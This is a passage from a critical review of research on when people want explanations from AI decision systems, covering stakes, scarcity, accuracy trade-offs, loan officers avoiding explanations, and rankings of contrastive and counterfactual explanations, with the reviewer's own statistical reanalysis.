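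Two of the researchers then classified each use as low, medium or high stakes. Ratings rose with the stakes, but the paper probably mislabels the size of the effect. It gives odds ratios of 2.15 for medium stakes and 3.18 for high stakes, both compared with low stakes. The odds ratio for high compared with medium stakes should then be about 3.18/2.15 = 1.48, but the paper gives 1.03, which is 3.18 − 2.15. Subtracting would be right if the figures were logarithms of odds ratios. The paper also reports p < .001 for this comparison, although the 95% confidence interval (0.83 to 1.24) includes 1, the odds ratio for no effect. If the figures are logarithms, the odds ratios for medium and high stakes are about 9 and 24.

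Two follow-up studies give clearer estimates. The samples, 258 Americans and 246 Britons, matched their national populations in age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated 29 uses of AI on a slider from 1 to 5. The question now referred to "understandable" AI, in case the word "explainable" had affected the earlier answers. Nine people who didn't know the hypotheses classified the uses.

| Difference in rated importance | US | UK |
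| --- | --- | --- |
| Medium stakes compared with low | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| High stakes compared with low | 1.49 | 1.52 |
| AI allocates something scarce, compared with not | 0.58 | 0.57 |

A gap of one and a half points on a five-point scale is large, and it was almost the same in both countries. However, the confidence interval for the American figure (1.42 to 1.55) is too narrow for conclusions about AI in general. The statistical model accounted for some people giving higher ratings than others, but not for other differences between uses with the same stakes. Having more people rate the uses would not make up for there being only 29 of them. The nine raters who judged the stakes also agreed only 70% of the time.

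A bigger problem is that parole and photo albums differ in much more than their stakes. Parole involves a scarce and desirable outcome, an institution with power over the person, and a risk of discrimination. Almost every use that allocated something scarce had high stakes, and none had low stakes, so the surveys couldn't separate the effect of scarcity from the effect of stakes.

### Changing the stakes within one situation

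Nussberger and colleagues ran an experiment with five situations in which an AI makes decisions: allocating vaccines, sending out first responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring staff, and choosing which standby passengers get on a flight. Each situation had four versions, combining high or low stakes with high or low scarcity. For the vaccines, the flu could be mild or deadly and the supply plentiful or very limited. Each of the 84 participants rated all twenty versions.

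High stakes raised the importance people attached to explainability by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. The two effects didn't interact (p = .754), so scarcity mattered about as much for a mild flu as for a deadly one. This fits the researchers' view that people want explanations to check decisions that could do serious harm and, separately, to know that whoever hands out something scarce is doing it fairly.

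The paper also gives these effects in standard deviations (d = 0.33 for stakes and d = 0.19 for scarcity), but these figures seem too low. If 0.85 points were 0.33 standard deviations, one standard deviation would be about 2.6 points, but ratings between 1 and 5 can't have a standard deviation above 2. Nussberger and colleagues may have standardised the effects in some other way. The differences in points are easier to interpret, and they suggest a moderate or large effect.

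Participants could easily have guessed what the experiment was about, because they saw the four versions of each situation one after another, with the differences in bold and underlined. Another 36 people failed the comprehension checks, so the results describe only the more attentive 70% of those who signed up. Still, the experiment is good evidence that people think explanations *ought* to matter more when more is at stake.

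### Later surveys of demand

Nussberger and colleagues collected their data between 2019 and 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, but newer surveys show the same pattern. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to name uses of AI that they considered high or low stakes. They most often named medicine as a high-stakes use, and choosing films or restaurants as low-stakes uses. Participants then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly various qualities would affect their trust in an AI. They rated a clear, understandable explanation 0.80 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

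People also rated every other quality on the list as more important when the stakes were higher. The rating for correcting for bias rose by 0.76 points, accuracy by 0.65, being adjustable in advance by 0.55, and deciding as the participant would want by 0.37. People may rate anything desirable as more important when a lot depends on the outcome. The rise for explanations was larger than the rise for accuracy, but the confidence intervals overlap (0.57 to 1.05 for explanations and 0.44 to 0.85 for accuracy), and accuracy may have had less room to rise if people already rated it highly for low-stakes uses.

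Liebherr, Gößwein and colleagues (2025), in *Working memory and the need for explainable AI*, also tested whether people who can hold more in mind want more explanation. They expected so because these people have more mental capacity for thinking about it. They gave 215 people in Germany, aged 20 to 83, a memory task that involved learning which number belonged in which box of a grid. The participants then read about three AI systems, which checked skin for cancer, set the price of car insurance and chose posts for a social media feed. They rated how important it was to understand each system's decisions on a scale from 0 to 10.

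| AI system | Mean importance of understanding it | Correlation with working memory | Correlation with self-rated intellect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin cancer check | 7.31 | .01 | −.01 |
| Car insurance price | 7.56 | −.01 | .14 |
| Social media feed | 6.20 | −.07 | −.00 |

People wanted to understand the cancer check and the insurance price more than the social media feed. The difference was highly statistically significant but not large, and the average rating for social media was still above the middle of the scale. Working memory made no detectable difference. The correlations were close to zero, which with 215 people rules out a link much stronger than about 0.2 in either direction, but not a weak one.

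The only significant correlation with a personal trait was between ratings for insurance and self-rated intellect, a four-item personality measure of how people see their own thinking. It would account for about 2% of the variation in ratings. Six tests like these would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result even if there were no real links, so I wouldn't put much weight on it without a replication.

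Car insurance scored as high as cancer, even though missing a cancer is surely worse than overpaying for insurance, so the severity of the outcome can't be all that matters. Perhaps people want to understand decisions they might dispute. A driver who learns that the insurer raised the price because of a postcode can complain or go elsewhere, while a patient can do less with an explanation of how the software analysed a mole. The study didn't include a question about this.

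Liebherr and colleagues interpret their results through the ELM, suggesting that high stakes lead people to use the central route and therefore look for thorough explanations. But participants in this study received no message to process, and people might want an explanation mainly as a sign that the company has nothing to hide. To find out which interpretation is right, researchers have to show people actual explanations, as Ahn and colleagues did when they asked people to rank several kinds in different situations.

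### When explanations cost accuracy

People in these surveys could call an explanation extremely important without giving anything up for it. In practice, people sometimes have to accept less accurate predictions to get one. A simple model that uses a patient's age and weight is easy to explain, whereas a deep learning system that combines hundreds of variables may predict better but be impossible to follow. However, a simple model can sometimes predict just as well.

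Nussberger and colleagues first checked whether people care about explainability only when they doubt an AI's accuracy. They asked 261 Americans to rate the importance of explainability for separate systems that were right 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level. So people don't seem to want explanations only as protection against inaccurate systems.

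In the next experiment, 112 participants used a slider to choose between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They did this for all four versions of the same five situations. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. A third experiment repeated this with 1,344 people, each of whom saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity. In the table, a positive number means that high stakes or scarcity moved people towards explainability. The first row comes from the earlier experiment and has a different scale.

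| Question | People | Versions of each situation seen | Effect of high stakes | Effect of scarcity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How important is explainability? | 84 | Four | +0.85 (d = 0.33) | +0.49 (d = 0.19) |
| Explainability or accuracy? | 112 | Four | −0.42 (d = 0.12) | −0.30 (d = 0.09) |
| Explainability or accuracy? | 1,344 | One | −0.28 (d = 0.06) | −0.15 (d = 0.03) |

The change of sign need not be a contradiction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deadly flu raises the value people put on an explainable system by 0.8 points and on an accurate one by 1.2 points. Both qualities then matter more, but the preference for explainability over accuracy drops by 0.4 points. A survey that covers only explanations would show the rise in their value but miss the drop in preference. Keswani and colleagues' separate ratings wouldn't have predicted such a drop either, since the importance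 of explanations rose at least as much as that of accuracy.

The effect of stakes was smaller when people saw only one version. Somebody who has just moved the slider for a mild flu and then reads about a deadly one can compare the two, and may feel that the answer should change. People who read about only one flu have to decide where "quite a lot more accurate" belongs on the slider without that comparison. They may put it in much the same place whether the flu is mild or deadly, because each person judges the situation they read about by its own standards. Nussberger and colleagues likewise think that people respond more to stakes when differences in them are easy to notice.

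Even in the third experiment, participants read that the flu could be mild or deadly before learning which it was. The researchers ran a further experiment without this hint, and the effect of stakes remained significant while the effect of scarcity didn't (p = .136). They also recruited participants for the second and third experiments from different websites, so the number of versions may not be the only reason for the smaller effect. I think the design with one version is a better guide to everyday life, because Jane has only one loan refusal to consider rather than a set of four to compare.

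The published values of d (0.12 and 0.06) again look low for the differences in points (0.42 and 0.28). In both trade-off experiments, the mean preference and its t-value imply a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the effects would be roughly 0.30 and 0.20 standard deviations, which is still small. The overall preference for accuracy was also modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation from indifference.

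The wording may have favoured accuracy. One end of the slider represented an AI that was not at all accurate, and it's hard to see why anyone would want that, however good its explanations were. The instructions also described inaccuracy in terms of mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues admit may have made accuracy seem more valuable. These problems don't easily explain why people favoured accuracy more strongly when stakes were high, although the word "mistakes" may well be more alarming when lives depend on the decision.

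### Is the preference for accuracy general?

The closest follow-up used more realistic options. In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025) asked 468 people to choose one of three systems for an organisation to use. The first was right 75% of the time and fully transparent, the second 85% and partly transparent, and the third 95% and not transparent. Each person chose for one of four areas: diagnosing an eye disease, screening job applicants, scoring credit or selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

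People showed no general preference for accuracy. The published mean and standard deviation imply that about a third chose each system. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. Among people who read about error rates and didn't have to justify their choice, about 41% chose the most accurate system in medicine and 27% in hiring, according to the fitted model.

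All four areas had high stakes, so high stakes alone can't account for the difference, but medical mistakes may still seem worse than the others. Hunsicker and colleagues also suggest that people don't expect to understand a medical explanation, and so lose less by going without one. Nussberger and colleagues found tentative support for this in their trade-off experiments, where people who thought a decision needed more human expertise favoured accuracy more. On this view, professionalism can reduce what people will give up for an explanation, even when the decision is serious. We should be cautious about the contrast between areas, though, because the area and the study's other experimental conditions together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices.

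Other studies also find that medicine is unusual, but their findings about patients conflict. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, van der Veer and colleagues found that 86–92% of participants in UK citizens' juries preferred accuracy in healthcare, while preferences were reversed in areas such as criminal justice. The same article cites a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues in which dermatology patients gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). The survey inferred these weights from people's choices among options that differed in several ways at once, so the weights depend on the range of options. If every system on offer is fairly accurate, accuracy will get little weight even from people who care about it a lot.

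It may also matter whether people imagine the consequences happening to them. Krügel, Uhl and Bodenschatz (2026), in *AI-Support-Systems in Health Care Decisions*, found that people who took the perspective of a patient favoured accuracy over explainability more strongly than those who took the perspective of a physician or a neutral observer. Their conference abstract gives no sample size or effect size, so it's hard to know how much this finding adds. In an exploratory experiment, Nussberger and colleagues found no difference in how important people said explainability was when they took a patient's or a decision-maker's perspective. Both results could be right, since perspective could change how people trade explainability against accuracy without changing how important they say explainability is.

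### When people would rather not know

Participants in the studies described so far answered hypothetical questions. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) instead asked online participants to act as loan officers and decide how a private US lender would allocate real $10,000 loans. They knew that the lender would act on a response picked at random. An AI had rated one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Most participants could choose whether to see an explanation of the AI's rating, and some could also choose whether to see the rating itself.

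Chan varied the participants' own stakes by giving some a fixed bonus and others a bonus if the borrowers repaid. The bonuses were small, at $0.50 fixed or $1.00 on repayment, according to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. If higher stakes simply increase demand for explanations, the participants whose bonus depended on repayment should have asked for them more often.

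Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes a December 2025 version of the paper, reports that about 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings and about 45% chose to see explanations. Participants with a stake in repayment were keener than the others to see the ratings but more likely to avoid the explanations. In a condition that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations.

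The explanations could reveal that the AI had marked a borrower down for being non-White or female. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the AI's recommendation, even though following it was the profitable choice. A participant who wants the bonus and also wants to feel fair therefore has a reason to avoid looking at the explanations, which is behavior Chan calls willful ignorance.

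Two comparisons support that reading over simpler ones, such as impatience or a dislike of extra text. In one version of the experiment, the gap between the two pay schemes almost vanished when participants saw arbitrary details in place of the borrowers' race and gender. *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), the registered plan for the study, specifies one such detail, whether the borrower's phone number was odd or even. The gap also shrank when Chan presented the explanation as purely financial. People who were merely impatient would have skipped these explanations too.

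This doesn't refute the surveys, because the stakes fell on different people. Participants in Nussberger and colleagues' studies judged how much an explanation matters when a decision has serious consequences for people such as patients or passengers. Chan raised the stakes for the person making the decision, who could lose by learning too much. A larger loan might make Jane want an explanation more, while a commission on profitable loans might make the officer want one less. Predicting the effect of stakes therefore requires knowing who bears them and what the explanation might reveal.

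### Misjudging what an explanation is worth

People may also turn down explanations because they don't see how the explanations would help. In a second experiment, Chan removed the conflict with fairness and asked participants to predict whether an actual past borrower had repaid. Participants first stated the most they would pay for an explanation of the AI's rating. Chan used a standard method in which the computer draws a random price and people buy at that price if it's no higher than their stated limit. Understating the limit wouldn't lower the price, so participants had no reason to do it.

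In the Harvard institute's example, the AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. The explanation would show whether that gap was the reason. Participants then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years studying full time for a professional certificate, which is much less worrying than losing a job.

An invented example shows how this new fact makes the explanation more useful. Suppose the gap is the reason for the label half the time, and high-risk borrowers repay 30% of the time whatever the reason. Without the fact about the certificate, the best guess is always that the borrower defaulted, which is right 70% of the time. The explanation wouldn't change that guess, so it isn't useful.

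Now suppose a borrower with a certificate repays 80% of the time if the gap caused the label, and 30% of the time if something else did. Without an explanation, guessing "repaid" is right 55% of the time. With an explanation, a participant can guess "repaid" if the gap caused the label and "defaulted" if something else did, and be right 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 70% = 75% of the time. If a correct guess pays $1, the explanation is now worth 20 cents.

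Chan's participants, by contrast, offered 25.6% less for the explanation after learning the extra fact. They may have felt that they already knew the important part, without considering how their actions would depend on what the explanation revealed. When Chan took participants through that reasoning step by step, their offers rose by 23.7%.

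## Six kinds of explanation in six everyday situations

Chan's participants had to say what an explanation was worth before seeing it. Ahn and colleagues instead showed people six explanations for each decision and asked them to rank the six. Their study combines stakes, time pressure and specialist knowledge in one design. It gives fairly good evidence that people's preferences change with the situation, but much weaker evidence about why.

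Ahn and colleagues recruited 839 American adults through the survey website Prolific between January and April 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared. They reserved one of the three rounds for people aged 55 and over, who are scarce on such sites. Half the participants finished in under 12 minutes. The researchers dropped incomplete and careless-looking responses, leaving 698 people in the analysis. They treated giving the same ranking on all five questions as a sign of carelessness, which is debatable, since a person may think that one explanation is best in every respect.

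### The situations

Each participant read one randomly chosen scenario and imagined being the person affected by the decision. About 116 people read each scenario. The researchers assigned the levels in the table.

| Situation | What the AI system reported | Stakes | Urgency | Professionalism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan refusal | A screening process had rejected the application | High | High | Medium |
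| Bad medical result | A risk of acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart), with advice to see a doctor | High | High | High |
| Good medical result | No disease behind a spell of dizziness and chest pain | Medium | Medium | High |
| Late arrival | The drive to an important meeting would take 20 minutes longer than usual | Medium | High | Medium |
| Wanted films | Science fiction, for someone who loves it | Low | Low | Low |
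| Unwanted films | Drama, for someone who prefers science fiction or action | Low | Low | Low |

Urgency here means having to decide promptly. Participants rated their scenario on all three properties from 1 to 5, and broadly agreed with the researchers. They rated the loan refusal, the bad medical result and the late arrival as higher-stakes and more urgent than either film scenario, and both medical results as more professional than the films (p < .001 for each pair).

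Unfortunately, the three properties are correlated across the six scenarios. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, stakes correlate at 0.91 with urgency and at 0.75 with professionalism. The scenarios at each level of stakes also cover different subjects. If people react differently to a loan refusal and a film suggestion, the reason may be the stakes, the urgency or the fact that one is about money. The two medical results make the fairest comparison because they share a subject, but one is good news and the other bad. Someone who has just heard that their heart is fine may not want the same things from an explanation as someone who has had bad news.

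### The explanations

The six explanations differ in how much they include and in what they compare the decision with. The comparisons are based on the idea that a person who asks why something happened usually has an alternative in mind, which philosophers call the foil. People often don't state the foil, so the explainer has to guess it. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) illustrates one type of contrast, between the same thing at two times, with the question of why some water was liquid yesterday but is solid today.

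A contrastive explanation picks out what differs between the actual case and the foil. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different outcome. The two are closely related, but Winikoff (2026) points out in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* that a contrastive question is about something that did happen, while a counterfactual question is hypothetical. A case-based explanation describes a similar case, which here has the same outcome.

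The table paraphrases the loan examples. Their applicant isn't the retired Jane but an unemployed single woman in her forties.

| Explanation | Point of comparison | Loan example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | None | You have never paid late, your credit score is a good 750, and you have $10,000 of credit and $20,000 in the bank, but you have no job or income. You are also single, female and paying rent. |
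| Counterfactual | A hypothetical you | You could have had the loan with a job paying over $40,000 a year. |
| Contrast with another person | Someone with the opposite outcome | You have no job or income. A customer who got a loan had a job and earned $32,500 more than you. |
| Contrast with your past | You at an earlier time | Two years ago you got a loan because you had a job paying over $40,000. Now you have no job or income. |
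| Similar case in full | Someone with the same outcome | The most similar customer we refused had never paid late either, had a good score of 600 and similar finances, and had no job or income. You are both single women in your forties. |
| Similar case in brief | Someone with the same outcome | The most similar customer we refused has a score 150 points lower than yours, which is still good, has $1,000 more credit, and is single. |

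The brief similar case doesn't mention the applicant's lack of a job or income, which all five other explanations include. She learns that the bank refused somebody else, but not why it refused either of them. The explanation is therefore close to a placebic one, although Ahn and colleagues didn't intend it to be and assumed that all six explanations were accurate and trustworthy.

The explanations also differ in several ways at once. In the loan example, the complete version has 62 words and the counterfactual has 19, and the complete version is the only one that makes no comparison. If people prefer it, they may like the detail or dislike comparisons. The options didn't include a short explanation without a comparison, such as "you have no job or income", which would have helped to separate these two reasons.

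### How much thinking people expected to do

Before participants saw any explanations, Ahn and colleagues measured their engagement by asking them to rate three statements from 1 to 5, one for each part of the MOA model. The motivation statement was about whether it felt "necessary for me to deliberately think and investigate the rationale behind the decision". The opportunity statement was about having "enough time" to do that, and the ability statement was about having "the required domain knowledge" to understand the information the system had used about the participant.

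The answers differed between situations much as the MOA model predicts. People who read about the loan refusal or the bad medical result reported more motivation than people who read about films (p < .001 for each comparison). Those who read about a medical result, good or bad, felt less able to make sense of the information than people in almost all the other scenarios. Those who read about running late for a meeting tended to report less opportunity to think the matter over.

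Participants rated what they expected of themselves before they had read any explanation, so the ratings don't measure how much effort anyone put into reading one. The opportunity rating is especially hypothetical, because participants were sitting at a computer with no deadline and only imagined being stuck in traffic. The motivation statement is also ambiguous, because a person can think it necessary to look into a diagnosis and still not feel like doing it. MacInnis and colleagues warned about this gap between importance and motivation.

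Still, the medical answers suggest that high motivation and low ability do occur together. Only the rankings can show whether people in that position relied on surface cues.

### Which explanations people preferred

Participants ranked the six explanations on five criteria: detail and completeness, ease of understanding, usefulness, trustworthiness, and overall preference. Across all scenarios, the complete explanation came first on every criterion and the brief similar case came last. The counterfactual was second to last for detail and ease of understanding, and the full similar case was second to last for usefulness and trustworthiness.

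The complete explanation's success is surprising if people generally prefer short explanations, which is how *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) summarises the cognitive research. Participants ranked the complete version significantly worse than four of the others for telling important information from unimportant, yet ranked it best for helping them understand the decision (p < .001). One wrote that it let them form "a big picture". People apparently tolerated some unimportant information in order to get everything that mattered.

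The order changed in three situations:

- **Loan refusal.** The counterfactual and the contrast with another person were the most popular, and people liked the complete explanation less than in any other scenario.
- **Late arrival.** The contrast with the past did about as well as the complete explanation. It blamed heavy snow, and noted that the usual, punctual journeys had been free of snow.
- **Bad medical result.** The contrast with another person did about as well as the complete explanation. It set the user's high cholesterol and blood pressure against those of someone who wasn't at risk.

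All three are urgent, unwelcome and at least moderately serious, but higher stakes may not be why contrasts work better in them. The scenarios also differ in how obvious the foil is. The driving app's message is that the journey will take longer *than usual*, so the usual journey is the obvious comparison. An applicant who has just been refused has approval in mind. People can prefer an explanation that answers their question even when little is at stake.

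Winikoff's experiment supports this reading. He showed 104 people two imaginary systems, a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three scenarios each. At the end, everybody compared a full explanation of each action with a shorter contrastive one. For the robot, people preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in the third. All three scenarios involved the same robot and low stakes, so stakes are unlikely to explain the reversal. In the third scenario, the contrastive explanation covered why the robot had flipped the pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people hadn't expected a toss, so they weren't wondering why the robot didn't do it.

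### Urgency and contrast

Ahn and colleagues are inconsistent about time pressure. In their results, they take the late-arrival scenario to suggest that a contrast with the past is especially suitable for urgent situations. In their discussion, however, they write that contrastive explanations were less effective in both time-sensitive and win-or-lose situations. The claim about win-or-lose situations is equally hard to reconcile with the results, where they describe the loan as one such situation and report that a contrastive explanation was among the favourites.

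A small study of automated buildings gives some support to the discussion's version. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025) presented 17 personal contacts with six puzzling scenes, such as a speaker that plays for no apparent reason. For each scene, participants ranked a plain causal explanation ("because..."), a counterfactual and no explanation. They tended to prefer the causal explanation when the scene involved time pressure, and the counterfactual when it suggested something they could do. They rated the causal wording much clearer (4.24 against 2.94 out of 5), but rated the content of the two about equally (3.53 against 3.65).

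Counterfactuals can be awkward to read. One of Trapp and colleagues' examples was that the blinds "would be rolled down completely if the plant lights were not off", which is hard to follow even without a deadline. However, the causal explanations did best in the first two scenes, which were also simpler, so people may just have been getting used to the task. Neither study put people under time pressure, and together they leave it unclear whether contrasts help people who are short of time.

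### Reasons people gave

Ahn and colleagues also asked participants to explain their rankings in their own words, and three quarters mentioned a quality of the explanations. The most common word was "easy" (126 times), followed by "clear" (66). "Detailed" came up only 34 times, which is odd because the most detailed explanation did well. People may praise simplicity in general but be less willing to give up information about their own case.

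Another 135 people said they chose an explanation because of a particular fact in it. In the loan scenario, 17 mentioned employment and 17 mentioned income, often with great confidence. One wrote that not having a job was "the most critical problem" and that no other reason mattered. The counterfactual and the contrast with another person, the two favourites for the loan, contain almost nothing except employment and income. So people may have preferred these explanations because they already agreed with the reasons given. Similarly, people in the syllogism experiments accepted invalid arguments if the conclusion was believable. An explanation that gave a true but surprising reason might have been less popular.

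In the medical scenarios, far fewer people based their choice on a particular fact (10 with the bad result and 12 with the good one), presumably because they didn't know which facts mattered. They may have fallen back on cues, as the ELM predicts. According to the path analysis, people in the medical scenarios found the complete explanation more understandable than people in the other scenarios did, although they also felt the least able to follow the information. A long list of measurements could reassure someone who can't judge any of them. Or these people may have needed more information because they started with less. A long but empty explanation would have distinguished these two possibilities, since only people relying on cues should like it.

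The complete explanation may also have done worse in the loan scenario because it gives the applicant's sex and marital status alongside her finances. US law forbids lenders to discriminate on either basis. Only five of about 116 people in this scenario objected to demographic details, as did 27 in the film scenarios, some of them worried about profiling. Others in the loan scenario may have marked the explanation down for the same reason without saying so.

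People also disagreed about comparisons. Thirteen wrote that they didn't like any, 14 that they didn't want the system to compare them with other people, and 17 that they liked comparisons with people similar to themselves. Their rankings matched their comments. The 17 ranked the two case-based explanations first and second, although the brief one came last overall. The groups are tiny, but this match is some reassurance that the rankings reflect people's actual tastes. It is less reassuring about people's ability to tell good explanations from poor ones, since those who liked comparisons were apparently willing to overlook a missing reason.

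### What a ranking can't show

In a ranking, one explanation can move up only if another moves down. The average of the ranks from 1 to 6 is always 3.5. A participant who found all six explanations excellent and one who found them all useless would give the same answers if they agreed on the order.

Because the study used rankings, it could only detect changes in the order of explanations. It can't show whether high stakes make people value every explanation more (b2 in the moderation formula), or whether people facing a loan refusal are harder to please than people choosing a film. For the same reason, the fall of the complete explanation in the loan scenario is ambiguous. People may have valued it less, or they may have valued it as much as people in the other scenarios did but valued the counterfactual even more.

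People also saw all six versions side by side, which made it easy to see what the shorter ones left out. Jane would see only one explanation and might not notice what was missing. Winikoff's data show how much this can matter. Separate groups read only full or only contrastive explanations, and their ratings of quality and level of detail didn't differ significantly in any of the six scenarios. When people later compared the two versions directly, they had significant preferences in four. With about 35 people in each group, the first comparison could have missed moderate differences. Even so, satisfaction will probably differ less between explanations seen alone than Ahn and colleagues' rankings suggest.

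### The path analysis

Ahn and colleagues used structural equation modelling to find out how situations affect preferences. This method fits several regression equations together, so a factor can be an outcome in one equation and a cause in another. They built a separate model for each of the six explanations. The outcomes were whether a participant ranked that explanation first or second on each of the five questions. The possible causes included the scenario, the participant's age, sex and education, their motivation, opportunity and ability, and three kinds of cognitive load.

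Intrinsic load is the difficulty of the information itself, which people rated for the explanations overall. They then ranked the explanations on extraneous load, the burden that the presentation adds, by how hard it was to pick out what mattered. They also ranked them on germane load, the effort that goes into understanding, by how much each one had improved their understanding of the decision.

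One path in the counterfactual's model runs from the good medical result to intrinsic load, with a coefficient of 0.18, and on from intrinsic load to overall preference, with a coefficient of 0.06. The coefficients are standardised, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in the first factor goes with a rise of that many standard deviations in the next. The indirect effect is their product:

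0.18 × 0.06 ≈ 0.01

A hundredth of a standard deviation is tiny. To turn it into people, suppose that a third of participants put the counterfactual in their top two, as would happen if everyone ranked at random. The standard deviation of that outcome is √(1/3 × 2/3) ≈ 0.47. One sixth of participants read the medical scenario, so its standard deviation is √(1/6 × 5/6) ≈ 0.37. If the model treats both as ordinary standardised variables, reading the scenario changes the outcome by

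0.0108 × 0.47 / 0.37 ≈ 0.014

This is 1.4 percentage points, or one or two of the 116 people who read that scenario. The same scenario's direct path to how detailed people found the contrast with the past was ten times as strong, at −0.11.

It is also uncertain whether such a small path exists. In a sample of 698, a simple correlation needs to reach about 0.07 to be significant at the 5% level, so 0.06 is borderline at best. Ahn and colleagues also examined many paths. Suppose each model had only the direct paths to the five outcomes from five scenarios (with the sixth as a baseline), three measures of engagement and three kinds of load. That makes 55 paths per model and 330 across the six models. If nothing had any effect, about 16 of them would still be significant by chance.

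### Signs that point the wrong way

The meaning of the path through intrinsic load is also unclear. Participants rated how difficult the information was, so a high score should mean hard. But Ahn and colleagues write that higher values indicate more manageable complexity, and conclude from averages above 3.5 that people coped in every scenario. On that coding, the path of 0.18 means that medical information was easier to understand, although the people who read it said they lacked the knowledge to understand it.

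When they interpret the path, however, they take a high score to mean a heavy mental load, and conclude that people valued counterfactuals in serious situations because the information was difficult. If that were right, averages above 3.5 out of 5 would mean that people struggled even with film suggestions. Depending on which way the scale runs, counterfactuals should be recommended either for people who find the information hard or for people who find it easy, and only the original data could settle which.

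The path coefficients don't follow the stakes very closely either. The path from the bad medical result to intrinsic load (0.11) is weaker than the path from the good result (0.18), although a risk of heart disease is more serious than an all-clear. In another passage, Ahn and colleagues link the loan and the two medical results to higher load, but the coefficients they quote are for the medical results and the late arrival.

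The results for ability have a similar problem. Ahn and colleagues write that people valued the counterfactual more when they felt *more* able, but their coefficients are negative (−0.09 for understandable and −0.07 for detailed), which means that people who felt more able ranked it lower. A few lines later, they interpret a coefficient of −0.1 for the brief similar case in the usual way, as showing that people who felt *less* able found it useful. The signs may be wrong, but if they are right, the counterfactual appealed slightly more to people who felt less able. That would make sense, because it was the shortest of the six explanations, and it would fit the advice in the MOA model to make things concrete for people who lack knowledge.

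The strongest paths in all six models come from germane load, with coefficients mostly between about 0.3 and 0.5, and Ahn and colleagues call it the most influential factor. But the germane load question asked how much each explanation had improved people's understanding of why they were given the decision, and one of the outcomes, understandability, was about how well an explanation helped people understand why the decision was made. Because these questions are nearly the same, the fact that people answered them similarly doesn't show how cognitive load affects judgement.

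### Mediation without much moderation

Even if every sign were corrected, Ahn and colleagues' models would mostly test mediation. They can't test the ELM's prediction about explanation quality because they don't compare good and poor explanations of the same kind or include an interaction between quality and motivation.

Comparing the models gives an informal check for moderation. If the loan scenario has a positive path in the counterfactual's model and none in the complete explanation's, the situation seems to change which explanation people prefer. But a path can be significant in one model and not in the other without the difference between them being significant. The models also aren't independent, because each participant puts exactly two explanations in the top two, so moving the counterfactual into the top two pushes another explanation out.

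The mediation analysis also has the usual limitation that it can't establish whether people's motivation and sense of ability had a causal effect, because Ahn and colleagues randomly assigned only the scenarios.

Finally, participants said which explanation they found most understandable, but the study didn't test whether they understood it, for example by asking what the bank would do if the applicant found a job. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that perceived and actual understanding can differ. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) found almost no relationship between them. In that study, 149 people reviewed online comments that an AI had classified as toxic or not, with the most influential words highlighted. Afterwards, people's ratings of their own understanding had a correlation of 0.014 with their scores on a 12-question test of how the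 system worked. People who felt they understood the system did trust it slightly more (a correlation of 0.20).

### Should explanations fit the person?

Ahn and colleagues conclude that designers should tailor explanations to the person and the situation. They suggest a chatbot could ask users about their knowledge and circumstances, or infer their preferences from data, as long as it explains those inferences and lets people correct them. It could also let users choose between simple and detailed explanations and click on any part they don't understand. They are wary of interfaces that make everyone think harder, because these could overload people who prefer to rely on intuition.

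Their data support tailoring explanations to the situation more than to the person. The favourites differed between the loan and the other scenarios, and for a refusal it seems sensible to tell people what would have changed the outcome. But with a single loan scenario and one wording of each explanation, a designer can't tell whether the difference came from the loan, the refusal, the high stakes or the particular wording. Preferences also reversed from one of the pancake robot's actions to the next, which is a reason for caution about generalising.

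Personal traits have small effects. Ahn and colleagues measured five decision-making styles, each with a single statement. Rational people say they decide logically and systematically, intuitive people go by hunches, dependent people consult others, avoidant people put decisions off, and spontaneous people make them on the spot. Rational participants reported slightly more motivation (0.07), opportunity (0.12) and ability (0.07) than others, and avoidant participants reported slightly less ability (−0.11). Younger people were more often avoidant (0.14), so the indirect effect of age on ability is 0.14 × −0.11, or about −0.015.

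A direct effect of 0.1, typical of those in the models, wouldn't help a designer much either. Suppose a trait divides people into equal halves and correlates at 0.1 with placing the counterfactual in the top two. If a third of people place it there on average, about 38% of one half and 29% of the other would do so. Most people in both halves would still leave it out of their top two, so knowing the trait would rarely change which explanation to show.

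Nimmo and colleagues are even more sceptical about personalisation. They tested whether age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits predicted how people engaged with, understood or trusted their comment-flagging system. Only age and openness, a trait that covers curiosity and interest in new ideas, were reliable predictors, with older people and more open people scoring lower on the test of understanding. Age and the five personality traits together explained about 11% of the variation in scores. But everyone in the study saw the same kind of explanation, so it can't show whether a different kind would have suited the people who understood less, which is what tailoring depends on.

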